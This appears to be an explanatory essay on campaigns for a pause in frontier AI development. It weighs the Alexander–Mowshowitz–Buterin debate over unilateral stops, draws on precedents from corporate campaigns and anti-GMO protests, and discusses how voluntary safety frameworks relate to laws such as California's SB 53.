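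The most heated argument is about what to do if nobody else will stop. The blogger Scott Alexander opposes campaigns that tell careful companies to stop alone and their staff to resign. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, summarises Alexander's reasoning that a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, so much of the hope lies in careful companies reaching powerful AI first and making it safe. On this view, persuading those companies to leave the race would damage that hope.

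Mowshowitz agrees that the world should prepare for a pause to fail, but he thinks resignations and public warnings would probably help either way. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects more strongly. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik Buterin, 2026), he argues that Alexander's fallback is in practice the same as an openly nationalist race, because in both, people who consider themselves the good side build dangerous AI as fast as they can.

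The two sides are closer on a joint pause. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander as saying that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is one among the companies most concerned about safety. A campaign for a joint pause could therefore attract people from both sides, as long as it didn't ask companies to stop regardless of what their rivals did.

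### What earlier campaigns suggest

The Midas Project, an American watchdog founded in 2024, runs corporate campaigns on AI. Such campaigns have a good record on farm animals, where they won promises from hundreds of food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. The Midas Project has mostly asked AI companies for narrower commitments than a pause, such as publishing safety policies and keeping to them. These demands are easy to meet, and outsiders can at least check whether a policy exists.

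Research on boycotts supports careful timing. The sociologist Brayden King studied American boycotts between 1990 and 2005 and found that they worked better when they attracted media attention and when the target's sales or reputation had already fallen. AI developers' sales are growing fast, but their reputations suffered after the break-ins. The weeks after an accident may be the best time to present a demand, if campaigners have one ready.

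European protests against genetically modified food are a closer precedent for a pause. In the late 1990s supermarkets removed modified ingredients from their own-brand products, and the European Union approved no new modified crops for several years. The sociologist Rachel Schurman attributes much of the movement's success to the structure of the food industry, in which competing retailers feared losing shoppers. Supermarkets could easily sell other food, but AI's business customers would find it harder to replace a frontier model.

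Amodei says recruits can also put pressure on developers. When they choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few people have done this. He has an obvious interest in telling this story, but campaigners could test the approach without much money or effort by asking graduates to tell developers that they won't join without a waiting period.

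### Would a pact lead to law, or delay it?

In 2023, 17 years after the Soy Moratorium began, the European Union adopted a regulation that bans the sale of soy, palm oil and several other products from land deforested after 2020. By the end of 2025, the EU had twice postponed the start, to December 2026, so the voluntary pact did not guarantee that the law would take effect on time.

Voluntary promises on AI have become law faster. Anthropic and OpenAI published their own safety frameworks in 2023. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish one, and a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. An Illinois law will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Companies that already do something voluntarily have less reason to oppose a law that makes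 their rivals do it too. But none of these laws limits how fast a developer may improve its models.

Congress could go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three federal proposals that would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government limit how fast models' abilities grow, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Parekh expects the new Democratic majorities in Congress to try to legislate, but notes that a bill would still need President Trump's signature.

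Trump could also treat voluntary promises as a reason not to legislate. He has praised the White House Accord for letting companies police themselves, and he earlier signed an order to curtail state AI laws. But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. Companies made their first safety commitments to the White House in 2023, and Congress has still passed no frontier AI law, but that doesn't show the commitments caused the delay.

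A campaign may be able to win an enforceable delay without Congress by persuading a large developer to write a 60-day wait into its published framework. The developer would not need an agreement with its rivals, and California could enforce the wait under SB 53, which lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project used the law in a similar way when it accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI said it had complied.

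The fine is tiny for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, and a developer can change its framework if it publishes its reasons. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in much the same way. Still, a developer that wanted to abandon the wait would have to say so publicly, giving campaigners and customers a chance to object.
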